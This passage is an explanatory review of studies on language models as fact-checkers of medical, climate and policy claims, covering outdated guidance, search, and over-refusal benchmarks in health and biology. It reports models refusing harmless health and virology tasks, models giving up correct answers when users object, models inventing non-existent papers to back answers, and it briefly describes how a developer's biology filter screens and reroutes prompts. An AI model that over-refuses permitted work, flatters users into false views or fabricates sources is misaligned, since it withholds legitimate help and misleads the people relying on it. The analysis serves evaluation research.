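However, not all the wrongful flags in this test were on accurate claims, because many posts on a cancer forum are questions or personal stories. One person asked whether an Epsom salt bath might help an inflamed prostate, and the two specialists disagreed about whether such a post counts as misinformation. Flagging it could be unhelpful without suppressing a correct statement.

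### A test in which models said yes to nearly everything

In one test, most models were too accepting rather than too suspicious. *Medical Causal Hypothesis Verification with Large Language Models* (Ahmed, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 17 hypotheses of the form "diabetes causes renal disease". Four clinicians had judged 11 of them supported and six unsupported. Most of the models accepted all 11 supported hypotheses, but they also accepted at least half of the unsupported ones, and several models rejected only one of the six.

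A model that answered "yes" to every question would have scored 11 out of 17, and five of the eight models scored 12. Their perfect record on true claims is therefore weak evidence that they recognised those claims as true.

The prompt probably explains a lot of this. It told the model to imagine being a medical researcher trying to provide evidence for the hypothesis, and to answer "yes" if such evidence exists in the scientific literature. Many false hypotheses have some evidence behind them. The prompt also asked for three papers with every "yes", and the models readily invented them. Mistral listed 46 papers, none of which exist.

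Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues gave nearly the opposite instruction. Their models could answer "support" only if five given sentences clearly supported the claim, and a third option was always available. This encouraged the models to hold back, whereas the other prompt encouraged them to find something in a claim's favour. Neither team ran the same claims under both prompts, which would be easy and would show how much of the gap comes from the wording.

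GPT-4o was the exception in Ahmed and colleagues' test, recognising only 54% of the true hypotheses, or six of the 11. One possible reason is that the researchers entered its prompts by hand but ran the other models through a programming interface. Its checking method may also have mattered. By its own account, GPT-4o searched outside documents and distinguished causes from associations, and requiring proof of causation could lead a model to reject a link that clinicians accept. But DeepSeek-R1 accepted every true hypothesis despite giving an account of a similarly strict method, and a model's account of how it reached an answer is not good evidence of what it did.

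The 54% figure may be wrong. The paper reports that GPT-4o gave nine correct answers out of 17. If six of those were true hypotheses that it accepted, the other three were unsupported ones that it rejected, and it said "yes" nine times in total. At three papers per "yes", that makes at most 27 papers. The paper reports 46, which would require at least 16 "yes" answers. GPT-4o would then have accepted at least ten of the 11 true hypotheses, and its results would have been similar to the other models'. These numbers cannot all be right, so the 54% deserves little weight.

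### When the model may answer "no verdict"

GPT-4o's caution is clearer in a far larger study, *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (Saju, Bleier and colleagues, 2025). The study tested five models on 61,514 claims, in 30 languages, that professional fact-checkers had already rated. The models could answer "true", "false" or "no verdict". GPT-4o had the highest accuracy, 73%, but gave no verdict on 43% of the claims.

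The accuracy figure covers only the claims on which a model gave a verdict. GPT-4o gave the right verdict on about 42% of all claims. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, had an accuracy of only 64%, but it withheld a verdict on just 10% of claims, so it gave the right verdict on about 57% of all claims. GPT-4o could be the best or one of the worst of these checkers, depending on how harmful a withheld verdict is.

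Saju and colleagues call these answers refusals, but the prompt offered GPT-4o this option. Using it was often sensible because the models had no search tool and many of the claims concerned obscure local facts. GPT-4o's rate of "no verdict" rose to 52% on 3,033 newer claims, from August 2024 to February 2025, but this looks more like good judgement than evasion. Among the newer claims about events after its training cutoff, it gave a verdict on fewer than half, and 84% of those verdicts were correct.

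The study does not give separate results for true claims, but one of its examples shows models rejecting one. A speaker said that Serbia's agricultural exports in the first months of 2011 were 40% higher than a year earlier. Fact-checkers rated this true. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B labeled it false, GPT-4o and the larger Llama model gave no verdict, and only Mixtral labeled it true. Mixtral labeled barely half of the claims correctly overall, so its correct label here was probably luck.

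All five models were also less accurate on claims stated as facts than on claims expressed as opinions (65% versus 79% for GPT-4o). This could matter for experts, whose claims tend to be specific and factual. Health was one of the easier topics, though. GPT-3.5 got 22% of health claims wrong, compared with 37% of claims about the economy and the environment.

GPT-4o took part in four of these tests, and its record on true or harmless material depends heavily on the test:

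| Test | Answers allowed | Result for GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Ryan and colleagues, clinical claims | True or false | Accepted 10 of 10 true claims |
| Pessianzadeh and colleagues, cancer posts | Misinformation or not | Left 194 of 234 other posts unflagged |
| Ahmed and colleagues, causal hypotheses | Yes or no, with papers | Accepted 6 of 11 true claims, on a doubtful count |
| Saju and colleagues, 30 languages | True, false or no verdict | No verdict on 43% of all claims, true and false |

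The researchers used GPT-4o at different times and in different ways, so the model itself may have varied a little, but the claims and the permitted answers probably matter more. GPT-4o also chose "I don't know" for 37% of Guan and colleagues' questions about revised guidelines, so it seems to have used an option to avoid answering whenever it had one. A company that wants to know how often its checker will flag true claims needs to test it with its own prompt and its own kind of claim, rather than rely on a figure from someone else's test.

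### More labels, and a checker that can see the answer

Most fact-checkers use more than two labels. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the American fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". The models could also answer "Not Enough Information". The researchers scored the models by macro F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for each label, with 1 being perfect. A label's F1 score combines how often the model gave that label to claims that had it and how often the model was right when it used the label.

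Without search or supplied evidence, standard models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3. Many of the errors behind these low scores may not be wrongful flags. If PolitiFact rates a claim "True" and the model answers "Mostly True", that counts as an error, although few people would say the model had flagged the claim.

In an earlier study by Hoes and colleagues, the model's accuracy depended heavily on how many labels it could choose from. According to DeVerna and colleagues, the model matched PolitiFact on only 10% of "True" claims when it had six labels. With two labels it was right about 70% of the time, and Saju and colleagues note that it did better on true claims than on false ones. The same study could therefore be cited to show that the model misses nine in ten true claims or that it is more accurate on true claims than on false ones.

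Reasoning models scored only 0.06 points higher on average, according to Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, a summary of the study. Web search helped OpenAI's models moderately, but Google's models rarely found useful sources, even though PolitiFact's articles are freely available online.

A database of summaries of those articles did help. For each claim, the system retrieved the most similar summaries and gave them to the model. The best system reached 0.90, up from 0.27 for the same model without the summaries.

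This result is less impressive than it seems because each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, so a model could get the right label by finding the matching summary and copying its last line. The result shows that models can reliably reuse a fact-check that someone has already written. This is useful because many false claims recur, as do true claims that people wrongly doubt. It could also reduce the harm from wrong fact-checks, which can make people worse at judging headlines. But it helps much less when a researcher says something new, because no one has written a fact-check of the claim yet.

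A fairer test of the models' judgement would remove the verdicts from the summaries and leave the evidence. If the score stayed near 0.90, curated evidence would also be a promising way to keep models from wrongly flagging true claims.

### Audits that contain only false claims

The best-known audits of chatbots cannot detect wrongful flags on true claims, because they test only false ones. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly picks false claims that are spreading online and puts them to ten leading chatbots. It asks about each claim in three ways: as a neutral question, as a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and as a request from someone who wants to spread it. A chatbot can repeat the claim, debunk it or decline to answer.

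All the claims in the test are false, so it can't measure how often a chatbot flags true claims as false. A chatbot that answered "that's false" to every claim would get a perfect score.

In August 2024 the chatbots repeated the false claim in 18% of their responses and gave no answer in 31%. A year later they repeated it in 35% and always gave an answer. NewsGuard correctly reported that the rate of false information had nearly doubled, but debunkings also rose, from 51% to 65%. Among the prompts that got an answer, the share of false responses rose from 26% to 35%, which is a real deterioration but much smaller than a near doubling.

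The chatbots had stopped withholding answers. If we ignore that the two audits tested different claims, 17 of the 31 percentage points that used to be non-answers became repeated falsehoods and 14 became debunkings. The same change may have helped people asking about true claims, because a chatbot that always answers has more chances to confirm them. NewsGuard could test this by adding true claims that sound false, such as a real but surprising side effect of a common drug, and reporting how often the chatbots reject them.

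## Tests against expert consensus, old and new

Most fact-checking tests treat correct answers as permanent. But medical experts revise some of their answers every year, and a model that learned an old answer may contradict a doctor who gives the current one. Several teams have built tests from such revisions. Others have examined how models handle surprising results, recent events and different degrees of expert confidence.

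### Questions whose answer changed

Vladika and colleagues tested whether models give the old or the new answer to the 512 questions on which Cochrane had changed its verdict. They collected the abstracts of Cochrane reviews published between 2000 and January 2024. GPT-4o-mini turned each review's objective into a question and its conclusion into one of three labels: supported, refuted or not enough information. A physician and a researcher with a background in biomedical engineering checked the labels for all 512 questions by hand.

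One question was whether long-term antibiotics help prevent repeated urinary tract infections in children. In 2011 the reviewers called for large, properly run trials. By 2019 they had concluded that the drugs may reduce the risk, but that the benefit may be small and doctors must weigh it against growing antibiotic resistance.

The team asked eight models these questions without giving them any evidence, and scored the answers against both the earlier and the latest verdicts. The paper concludes that all eight did better on older knowledge, but its results show this for only six. One of the six, Mistral 24B, did better by only 0.2 points on a 100-point F1 scale. The other two models scored higher on the latest verdicts, Llama 3.3 by 7.4 points and OLMo 2 by 2.9.

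The scores are also too close to chance to show much about what the models had learned. Each score is the average of the shares of questions that a model got right under each of the three labels, so random guessing scores about 33%. The eight models scored 35% to 40% against the earlier verdicts and 31% to 39% against the latest ones. They gave the outdated answer on 32% to 41% of the questions, compared with 33% for random guessing.

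The mix of labels can also make a cautious model look outdated. "Not enough information" was the earlier verdict on 237 questions and the latest verdict on 160. A model that always gave this answer would match 77 more old verdicts than new ones, even if it had learned nothing from either set of reviews.

Most of the changes were from an open question to a firm verdict, so when a specialist cites the latest review, an outdated model is more likely to withhold agreement than to call the claim false.

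Such changes are also fairly rare. Cochrane had changed its verdict on 512 of about 13,700 questions, or less than 4%. Such outdated verdicts can therefore explain only a small share of a model's errors on medical claims in general. They probably explain more of its errors on specialists' claims, because specialists have more reason to discuss recent changes.

### Does a model know the new answer better than the old one?

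The multiple-choice test by Guan and colleagues gives clearer evidence that old guidance influences a model's answers. Each question offered the current recommendation, an outdated one, two plausible recommendations that matched neither guideline, and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the outdated recommendation 15% of the time and the two that matched neither guideline only 3% of the time combined. If it had been guessing whenever it didn't know the current guidance, it would have chosen those two about twice as often as the outdated one.

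Every model in the test, including GPT-5, chose the current recommendation far more often than the outdated one. When the researchers changed the year in the questions so that the older guideline's recommendation was correct, the models' accuracy fell to between 25% and 54% of what it had been for current guidance. This seems to contradict Vladika and colleagues, who found that most models did better on old answers.

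Differences between the models do not explain the conflict, because the results also conflict for Qwen 2.5 7B, which was in both tests. It scored higher on Cochrane's earlier verdicts than on the latest ones, but in the other test it chose the current guideline recommendation 60% of the time and the outdated one 24% of the time.

The form of the questions is a better explanation. A model can do well on questions about current guidance by choosing whichever option looks like the best medicine, but if it ignores the year and does the same for past guidance, it will answer wrongly. Vladika and colleagues gave their models no written recommendations to choose from, so the models had to recall what the evidence showed and judge whether Cochrane would consider it sufficient, which is difficult even for someone who knows the subject well.

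Both teams also found that accuracy was lower on more recent material. This is compatible with models knowing current guidance better than the guidance it replaced, because the two findings rest on different comparisons. A model may know the 2022 version of an asthma guideline better than the 2015 version, but less well than a diabetes guideline that has not changed since 2012.

Another experiment by Guan and colleagues came closer to asking models to check an expert's claim. For every year from 2000 to 2026, they asked whether a model agreed with a statement according to the most recent guideline in that year. They did this with both the current recommendation and the outdated one. A perfectly accurate model would switch from agreeing with the outdated recommendation to agreeing with the current one in the year of the update.

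GPT-5 did this for fewer than 4% of the guidelines. For 78%, its answers followed no coherent pattern over the years. It never rejected the same current recommendation in every year, but two smaller models did, Qwen 2.5 7B for 18% of the guidelines and Llama 3.1 8B for 15%. On those topics, the small models would probably disagree consistently with a doctor who cited current guidance. GPT-5's answer might depend on which year the doctor mentioned.

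### When the model has the new guideline

Supplying the current guideline mostly solves the problem of outdated knowledge. Zeng and colleagues tested 14 models on 1,709 guideline revisions, giving them the earlier recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline for each one. They judged whether each answer recognised the revision, was clinically correct, and fully incorporated the new guidance.

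Even the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a gap of 20.1 points between recognising revisions and fully incorporating them. However, 91.6% of its answers were clinically correct, so far fewer than a fifth contradicted the guideline. Many answers that did not fully incorporate a revision left out a detail, such as which patients the advice applies to. Longer recommendations were harder to incorporate fully, probably because they contain more details to omit.

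Two clinicians checked 300 answers from Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and judged 144 incomplete. They considered 61 of those clinically wrong and the other 83 still acceptable as advice.

For an expert making a correct claim, the most worrying failure is a model that keeps to the old recommendation even when given the new one. Qwen3-4B retained outdated content in 5.9% of its answers. An instruction to prioritize the updated evidence lowered this to 4.3% and raised the share of clinically correct answers from 80.2% to 82.6%, but the share that fully incorporated the revision barely changed.

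Outdated content was most common, at 10.7%, when the revision changed the strength or certainty of a recommendation. The rate was 3.0% when the guideline had added something new. For example, if a committee upgrades a treatment from "may be considered" to "recommended", a model could name the right treatment but still tell a specialist that "recommended" is too strong.

GPT-5 extracted the revisions, verified them and graded the answers, so its mistakes could affect every stage. However, its grades matched the clinicians' on 85% to 99% of the answers they checked, depending on the question. Grading with a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave almost the same gap for Qwen3-4B.

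### When the evidence is surprising

A model may also resist a correct claim because the result is surprising. *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation* (Zeevi, Jensen and Strome, 2026) used logic puzzles to separate what the evidence implied from what a biologist would expect.

In the puzzles, several laboratories have run some of the same experiments, but a copying accident has reversed all the results in some laboratories' records, so increases appear as decreases. If two laboratories report the same direction for a shared experiment, either both records are reversed or neither is. If they report opposite directions, exactly one is reversed. The model has to use many such comparisons to work out which records are reversed.

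Each puzzle had 12 laboratories and 24 constraints. The best solution satisfied 23 constraints, one rival satisfied 22, and every other solution satisfied at most 21. The researchers first stated the constraints directly. Then they wrote them up as laboratory reports, arranged so that the rival solution matched expected biology better than the best one did.

A third version removed that advantage by reversing both laboratories' reports of selected experiments. If both had reported that a treatment lowered a gene's activity, both now reported that the treatment raised it. The laboratories still agreed, so the logic of the puzzle was unchanged.

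| How the researchers presented the 48 puzzles | GPT-5.6 Sol found the best solution | Claude Opus 5 found the best solution |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints stated directly | 90% | 96% |
| Reports in which expected biology favours the rival | 65% | 27% |
| Reports with no such preference | 77% | 79% |
| Biology favours the rival; model told to formalise the problem | 88% | 44% |
| As above, and told that two laboratories ran each experiment | 85% | 92% |

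Opus 5 chose the rival solution in 71% of cases when biology favoured it, but in only 2% when biology did not. GPT-5.6 Sol also did better when the rival lacked that support, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

Opus 5 chose the rival solution, which broke two constraints, although the prompt allowed for only one faulty relation. A biologist might still defend that choice, because the rival solution matched expected biology in 15 to 21 more of the 44 reports and broke only one more constraint. Zeevi and colleagues do not claim that following the constraints is always more scientifically correct. The comparison between the two models may also not be entirely fair, because GPT-5.6 Sol helped to write the experiments and proposed the expected results, which no one checked independently.

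The last row of the table shows that Opus 5 could solve the puzzles once a single sentence about the design of the experiments made clear which reports belonged together. A scientist with a surprising result may therefore get a fairer assessment by explaining which earlier experiments are comparable and which are not.

*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) found that AI models were, on average, about as accurate on counterintuitive policy findings as on obvious ones. The study tested four models on 40 findings from published research. One of the counterintuitive findings was that more parents collected their children late when daycare centres fined them for it. For 26 of the findings, the models had to say whether the policy caused an increase, a decrease or no significant change. They were right 69% of the time on the counterintuitive findings and 68% on the obvious ones.

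The difference appeared when He asked the models to reason step by step, which raised accuracy by 27 points on the obvious findings but by only 14 on the counterintuitive ones. He suggests that the models start reasoning from the intuitive answer and do not always abandon it. Asking the same question ten times and taking the most common answer barely helped, because the models tended to repeat the same mistake.

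The models also differed greatly on the counterintuitive findings, with GPT-5.2 right 94.5% of the time and the older GPT-4.1 only 43.2%. These percentages come from just eight findings, and researchers still dispute at least one of them, that laws allowing people to carry concealed handguns increase violent crime. Even so, the gap suggests newer models can largely overcome this problem.

A false report of expert agreement lowered accuracy more than a surprising result did. When the prompt mentioned an invented "analyst consensus" that the policy had no effect, accuracy across the 26 findings fell from 72% to 34%. A model could therefore reject a researcher's correct result because another user claimed that an expert consensus contradicts it.

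### Why a model should resist some evidence

A model that accepted every piece of evidence would never wrongly reject a surprising result, but it would be dangerous. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, 2026) replaced the name of the treatment in reports of real clinical trials with an invented word, an unrelated medical treatment, an object such as a bowling ball, or a toxic or illicit substance such as mustard gas. It then asked nine models whether the outcome was higher, lower or the same with this "treatment", with "uncertain" as another option.

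The models mostly reported whatever the altered trials showed. One model's answer described a SIM card as perhaps a flat, absorbable material, but another's pointed out that cocaine made no sense as part of an HIV treatment and questioned the article. Even when the prompt urged scepticism, no model's average rate of "uncertain" answers was 13 or more points higher for the altered treatments than for the real ones.

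The questions asked what the studies showed, so a faithful summary was a reasonable response. But the models answered "uncertain" more often when they had no trial reports, which suggests that the reports overrode some of their relevant knowledge. A patient who pasted a fraudulent study into a chatbot would want it to still use that knowledge.

How much a report should change the probability a model assigns to a claim depends on how plausible the claim was beforehand. Suppose a trial result is 20 times as likely if a treatment works as if it does not. If one in five treatments of this type works, the odds before the trial are 1:4. The result raises them to 20:4, a probability of about 83%. If mustard gas has a one-in-a-million chance of being a good treatment, the same result raises that chance to only about one in 50,000.

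A model with good judgment would therefore accept the first claim and reject the second, even though the trials are equally strong. A test of this ability would need both absurd results and true results that most people find surprising.

### Events after the training cutoff

A model's knowledge is most outdated for very recent events, about which it has learned nothing. *RealFactBench* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared seven models on claims from before 2024 and claims from 2025. GPT-4o's F1 score fell from 70 to 49 on the newer claims, and the share it answered "unknown" rose from 7.5% to 29%. The correlation between its verdicts and the correct ones fell from about 0.4 to roughly zero, so its verdicts on the newer claims were no better than guesses.

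Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better, with its score falling from 73 to 64 and its "unknown" answers rising from about 6% to 9%. It was one of the more recent models in the test, and the researchers used the same dates for every model even though the models' training cutoffs differed. The newer claims may also have been harder for other reasons, so the cutoff may not explain the whole decline.

The scores do not show how many of the errors were true claims rejected as false. In the same test, however, Moonshot-V1, a Chinese model, tended to label emotionally charged statements as rumours without enough evidence. This tendency could lead it to reject true claims, because someone reporting a real emergency is likely to write emotionally.

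In January 2026, chatbots rejected a true report that the United States had captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours after the raid, the magazine *Wired* asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen", according to *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2026). Perplexity, a search-based chatbot, also denied the capture and said that sensational claims about it "likely originate from misinformation".

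*Wired* considered these answers expected behaviour, because the version of ChatGPT it used had a training cutoff of September 2024. The Tow Center, the Columbia University research group that wrote the CJR article, disagreed. When it asked ChatGPT the same question two days after the raid, the chatbot searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI was unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center blamed the system that decides when to search.

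Both explanations seem partly right. The model did not know about the capture because of its cutoff, and without a search the chatbot did not find out. The comparison is imperfect because far more news coverage existed after two days than after a few hours.

A Perplexity spokesman told *Wired* that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so devoted less computing power to the answer. A true but astonishing event can look like a scam, so a filter meant to save computing power on dubious questions may prevent a search when the user most needs one. A pharmacist asking about a drug recall announced that morning could face the same problem.

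### What web search repairs

Yang and colleagues gave two of their models a web search tool and, to save money, retested them only on the claims they had got wrong. Moonshot-V1 corrected 60% of its errors and GPT-4o corrected 53%, which raised GPT-4o's overall F1 score from 64.5 to 83.8. The true improvement may be smaller, because the test could not detect cases where searching would have changed a correct verdict to a wrong one.

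Guan and colleagues tested search on all their questions and found much less benefit. GPT-5's accuracy on current guidance rose from 80% to 85% with one set of medical search tools but fell to 77% with another. The 80% starting figure is higher than the 71% from their main test. GPT-4.1's accuracy changed by about one point in either direction.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Search helps most when the model lacks a fact that many websites report, as was the case within two days of Maduro's capture. Changed medical guidance is harder, because a search can return both the old recommendation and the new one. In one failure that Guan and colleagues describe, the model found the right guideline but also retrieved other documents from the web, and still answered incorrectly. The researchers blame conflicts between the documents.

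Search also cannot help if the system never runs a search or if the evidence is not online. Developers could partly fix the first problem by requiring a search before a chatbot says that a recent event did not happen. They could also have the system check the dates of guidelines and prioritize the latest version from the issuing body. Zeng and colleagues' results suggest that a few errors would remain even then.

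### How firmly experts hold a claim

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, labels many of its statements with the confidence its experts have in them, such as "medium confidence" or "high confidence". *CLIMATEX* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2023) was an early test of whether models can identify these labels. It used 8,094 labeled statements from IPCC reports and found that the models of the time had some ability to do so.

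Researchers usually call a model calibrated if the probabilities it gives to claims match how often those claims turn out to be true. Lacombe and colleagues instead measured whether a model's confidence matches the experts' confidence. Researchers can use this method to test a model on predictions about the climate in 2100 without waiting for the outcome. Its weakness is that the experts may themselves be too sure or too cautious.

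A model that overstates or understates the certainty of a finding can wrongly contradict an expert. If it treats a medium-confidence finding as settled, it may say that a scientist who correctly describes the uncertainty is playing down the risk. It may also answer "not enough evidence" when a scientist plainly states a high-confidence finding that it treats as doubtful.

More recent work suggests that overstatement is a real problem. Tamang (2025), in *AI sees Climate Change as Hotter than Human Experts*, compared models with statements about climate impacts from the IPCC's 2023 synthesis report. The models frequently overestimated the impacts, and did so more strongly when told to answer as a climate scientist. A model with this tendency might reject a scientist's accurate estimate as too low, although Tamang did not test how models respond to scientists' claims.

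Asking a model to act as an expert also backfired in He's study of policy research, but in the opposite direction. When the prompt described the model as an experienced econometrician, its accuracy on the 26 directional questions fell from 72% to 53%, and it erred mostly by answering "no significant change". An expert persona seems to make a model imitate what it associates with the profession, which may be alarm in one field and excessive caution in another.

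### Giving up a correct answer

A model that can state the expert consensus may still abandon it when a user objects. University College London (UCL) and UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, tested this for their report *Can We Trust AI on Climate?* They presented it at the COP31 climate conference on 16 November 2026, according to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026).

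The Ukrainian news site InternetUA reports in *ШІ може поширювати неправдиву інформацію про зміну клімату* (2026) that the best models answered 88% to 96% of questions about basic climate facts correctly. When they had to judge whether particular evidence supported a scientific claim, their accuracy was only 71% to 77%. The second task is much closer to checking an expert's claim, so a high score on climate facts is poor evidence that a model would check expert claims well.

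In another part of the study, the researchers repeatedly disputed correct answers from 15 models. Accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points, and about 80% of the reversals came after the first objection. Every model eventually gave up correct answers and adopted the user's false view. Bot Mutiny's *Chatbots can change correct climate answers when challenged* (2026) cautions that this result applies to the conversations tested and does not mean every model changed every answer.

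This weakness could help an expert whose correct claim a chatbot has rejected, because a single objection might be enough to make it agree. But the chatbot might agree just as readily with someone who is wrong, so the expert could not treat its agreement as confirmation. Consistent test results can also mislead, because a model that repeats the consensus in every single-question test may still stop supporting it in a conversation with someone who denies it.

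A model's accuracy also depends on the user's language. The researchers tested five of the models in 13 languages, and InternetUA reports accuracy above 88% in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, but 81.4% in Urdu and 78.3% in Swahili. A doctor or climate scientist working in Swahili may therefore get wrong answers more often than a colleague asking the same questions in English, even before either disputes an answer.

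## Refusals and disclaimers on legitimate medical and biology questions

Most refusals of legitimate medical and biology questions occur because the subject could be dangerous, not because a claim's truth is in doubt. Developers train models and filters to avoid subjects such as poisons, self-harm and dangerous pathogens, and a harmless request about one of these can look much like a harmful one.

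### Harmless health questions that models refuse

*Health-ORSC-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measures such refusals by giving 30 models harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The researchers had Kimi-K2, a model with few restrictions, rewrite 2,306 harmful health requests from earlier safety tests as harmless requests on similar subjects. They kept the 31,920 rewrites that at least four of seven moderation models classified as harmless.

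The researchers grouped about 1,000 prompts that at least ten of the 30 models refused into a hard set. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, refused 81% of these, more than any other model. GPT-5 refused 67%, and Alibaba's Qwen-Max refused 0.1%.

The 81% figure is a poor guide to ordinary health questions. At least ten of the 30 models refused every prompt in the hard set, which alone would make the average refusal rate on that set at least 33%, and the actual average was 42%. A doctor with a routine clinical question would probably meet far fewer refusals.

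One of the benchmark's seven categories is medical misinformation, where the concern is that the model will help someone spread a falsehood. This category accounts for about 180 of the hard prompts.

| Model | All hard prompts refused | Medical misinformation | Biological or chemical harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 82% | 86% |
| GPT-5 | 67% | 68% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 50% | 42% | 83% |
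| Gemini 3 Pro | 47% | 62% | 21% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41% | 22% | 74% |
| BioMistral-7B (a medical model) | 10% | 12% | 5% |
| Qwen-Max | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |

On average, the 30 models refused 42% of the misinformation prompts, the same share as for the hard set as a whole. Individual models varied much more from subject to subject. Claude Opus 4.1 refused biology and chemistry prompts at twice the rate of misinformation prompts, while Gemini 3 Pro did roughly the reverse. A company that found that Gemini refused few toxicology questions could not assume that it would also refuse few questions about vaccine rumours.

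Most of the prompts ask a model to write or explain something rather than check a claim, and some are strange. One asks for a scheme for "reframing dermoscopy hues so they buttress an illusory melanocytic story", which seems to mean making the colours in a magnified image of skin support a false account of its pigment cells. The benchmark counts this prompt as harmless, but fifteen models refused it, and many dermatologists would agree with them.

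Another prompt asks how a breathing specialist's statements about climate and breathing "subtly redirect lay understanding". Twenty-one models refused to answer. These refusals are harder to justify, because a sociologist might well ask such a question. GPT-5 answered with an analysis of how experts frame their statements.

Some of the refusals counted as mistakes were probably right, because the "harmless" label is not fully reliable. A prompt could enter the benchmark even if three of the seven moderation models classified it as harmful, and the human annotators checked a sample of the original harmful requests, not the rewrites.

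The method of counting refusals is a further problem. Zhang and colleagues searched each reply for typical refusal phrases. Separately, they had another model, Grok-4, judge how much help each reply gave. They report that GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 scored high on both refusals and helpful answers. If GPT-5 had refused 67% of the prompts, it could have answered at most 33%, which few people would call high. The phrase search probably also caught replies that apologised or declined one part of a request and then helped with the rest.

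Counting refusal phrases can also make a model look more helpful than it is. Qwen-Max refused almost nothing, but Grok-4 rated only about 70% of Qwen-Max's replies as partial or full answers. Meditron-7B, a medical model, refused 7% of the prompts and answered fewer than 10%, so most of its replies were neither refusals nor answers. Qwen-Max also refused fewer of the harmful requests than the GPT, Gemini and Llama models. None of the 30 models both refused very few harmless prompts and reliably refused harmful ones.

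### Two biology benchmarks that seem to disagree

In biology, one benchmark suggests that wrongful refusals are rare and another that they are routine. The first, *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), tested 52 models from ten developers on 542 questions, asking each question ten times. Fifteen biologists and biosecurity experts wrote the questions by hand. They considered 398 too dangerous to answer for the general public and the other 144 safe for anyone.

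Most of the models answered more than 98% of the safe questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored lowest, at 76%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 79%. Several other Claude models scored between 86% and 89%. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, a summary from the organisation that built the benchmark, rounds the lowest score to 75% and calls over-refusal "a minority failure mode".

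The second benchmark, BioSecBench-Refusal, contains 61 routine research tasks, adapted from published papers, and 46 tasks that conceal a hazard. It tests AI agents, which are models that work through a job in several steps using software tools. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* reports results for 16 configurations, each a model combined with the software that runs it as an agent. These configurations refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks.

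The choice of models does not explain the gap, because both tests included OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It answered at least about 98% of BioTIER's safe questions, but 44% of LatchBio's routine tasks ended in a refusal.

The kind of work is part of the explanation. BioTIER's safe questions are single messages, most of them short and conceptual, like the questions a student might ask. An agent analysing data may exchange many messages with the model, and a filter could block any of them. If a filter has a 3% chance of blocking each message in a legitimate project, a job that needs ten messages has a 74% chance of avoiding a block, compared with 97% for a single question.

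Vocabulary probably contributes to refusals too. LatchBio's routine tasks are full of terms such as "pathogen" and "immune evasion", which virologists can hardly avoid. In nearly every configuration, the refusal rate was higher for routine tasks than for hazardous ones, and the gap widened from the lowest laboratory safety level to the third of four. A filter that detected the hazard itself would have produced a higher refusal rate for the hazardous tasks.

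LatchBio also reports that configurations that refused more routine tasks refused more hazardous ones too, with a correlation of 0.91, and takes this as a sign that surface wording triggers both kinds of refusal. This evidence is weaker, because a stricter system will refuse more tasks of both kinds whatever triggers its refusals.

Most of the refusals came from filters in front of the model. For GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model refused only 4%. When a biologist rewords her request to persuade the model, the filter may be what blocked it. Further training of the model would also leave those 40% of tasks blocked.

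LatchBio then asked the agents to judge whether each task was acceptable instead of carrying it out. GPT-5.5's own refusals of routine tasks rose from 4% to 20%, while the filter still blocked 40%. Refusals of hazardous tasks rose much less, with GPT-5.5 and xAI's Grok turning down 14.5% to 19.6% of them, compared with 13% before. LatchBio takes this as a preliminary sign that reasoning can improve risk assessment, but the instruction seems to have mostly made GPT-5.5 warier.

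The benchmarks also use different rules for what a model should refuse. BioTIER's 398 dangerous questions include 149 about legitimate research that could be misused, such as general methods for engineering viruses or measuring how much of a pathogen a sample contains. Marshall and colleagues want models to answer these questions for verified researchers and refuse everyone else. A blocked virology analysis could therefore count as an over-refusal in LatchBio's test and as a correct refusal in BioTIER. No one has scored the same tasks by both rules, so the size of this effect is unknown.

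The gap also narrows when BioTIER's refusals are broken down by subject. The harmless questions that cautious models refused were mostly on subjects close to dangerous ones, such as virology and biosafety. These subjects make up ten of the 24 themes among the safe questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score means it refused about 34 of 144 safe questions. If all of those refusals fell in the ten themes, and all 24 themes were equally large, the model would have refused more than half of the harmless questions in the areas where a virologist works. BioTIER's headline result is the better guide for a biology student, but LatchBio's is probably better for a researcher who wants an agent to analyse data on a pathogen.

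### How the Claude Fable 5 filter works

The widely used filter on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 shows how a developer sets limits on biology questions and changes them. When Anthropic released the model in June 2026, HLTH (2026), a health industry outlet, reported that the company was redirecting "certain sensitive queries" to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the company intentionally blocked almost all biology queries at launch.

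Anthropic's classifiers check both the requests to Fable 5 and its output for biology content that the company wants to restrict. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that at launch classifiers screened each prompt for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or AI model engineering, and that flagged prompts never reached Fable 5. A weaker model answered them, or the system refused them. By August, Claude Opus 5 was the weaker model that answered flagged biology prompts.

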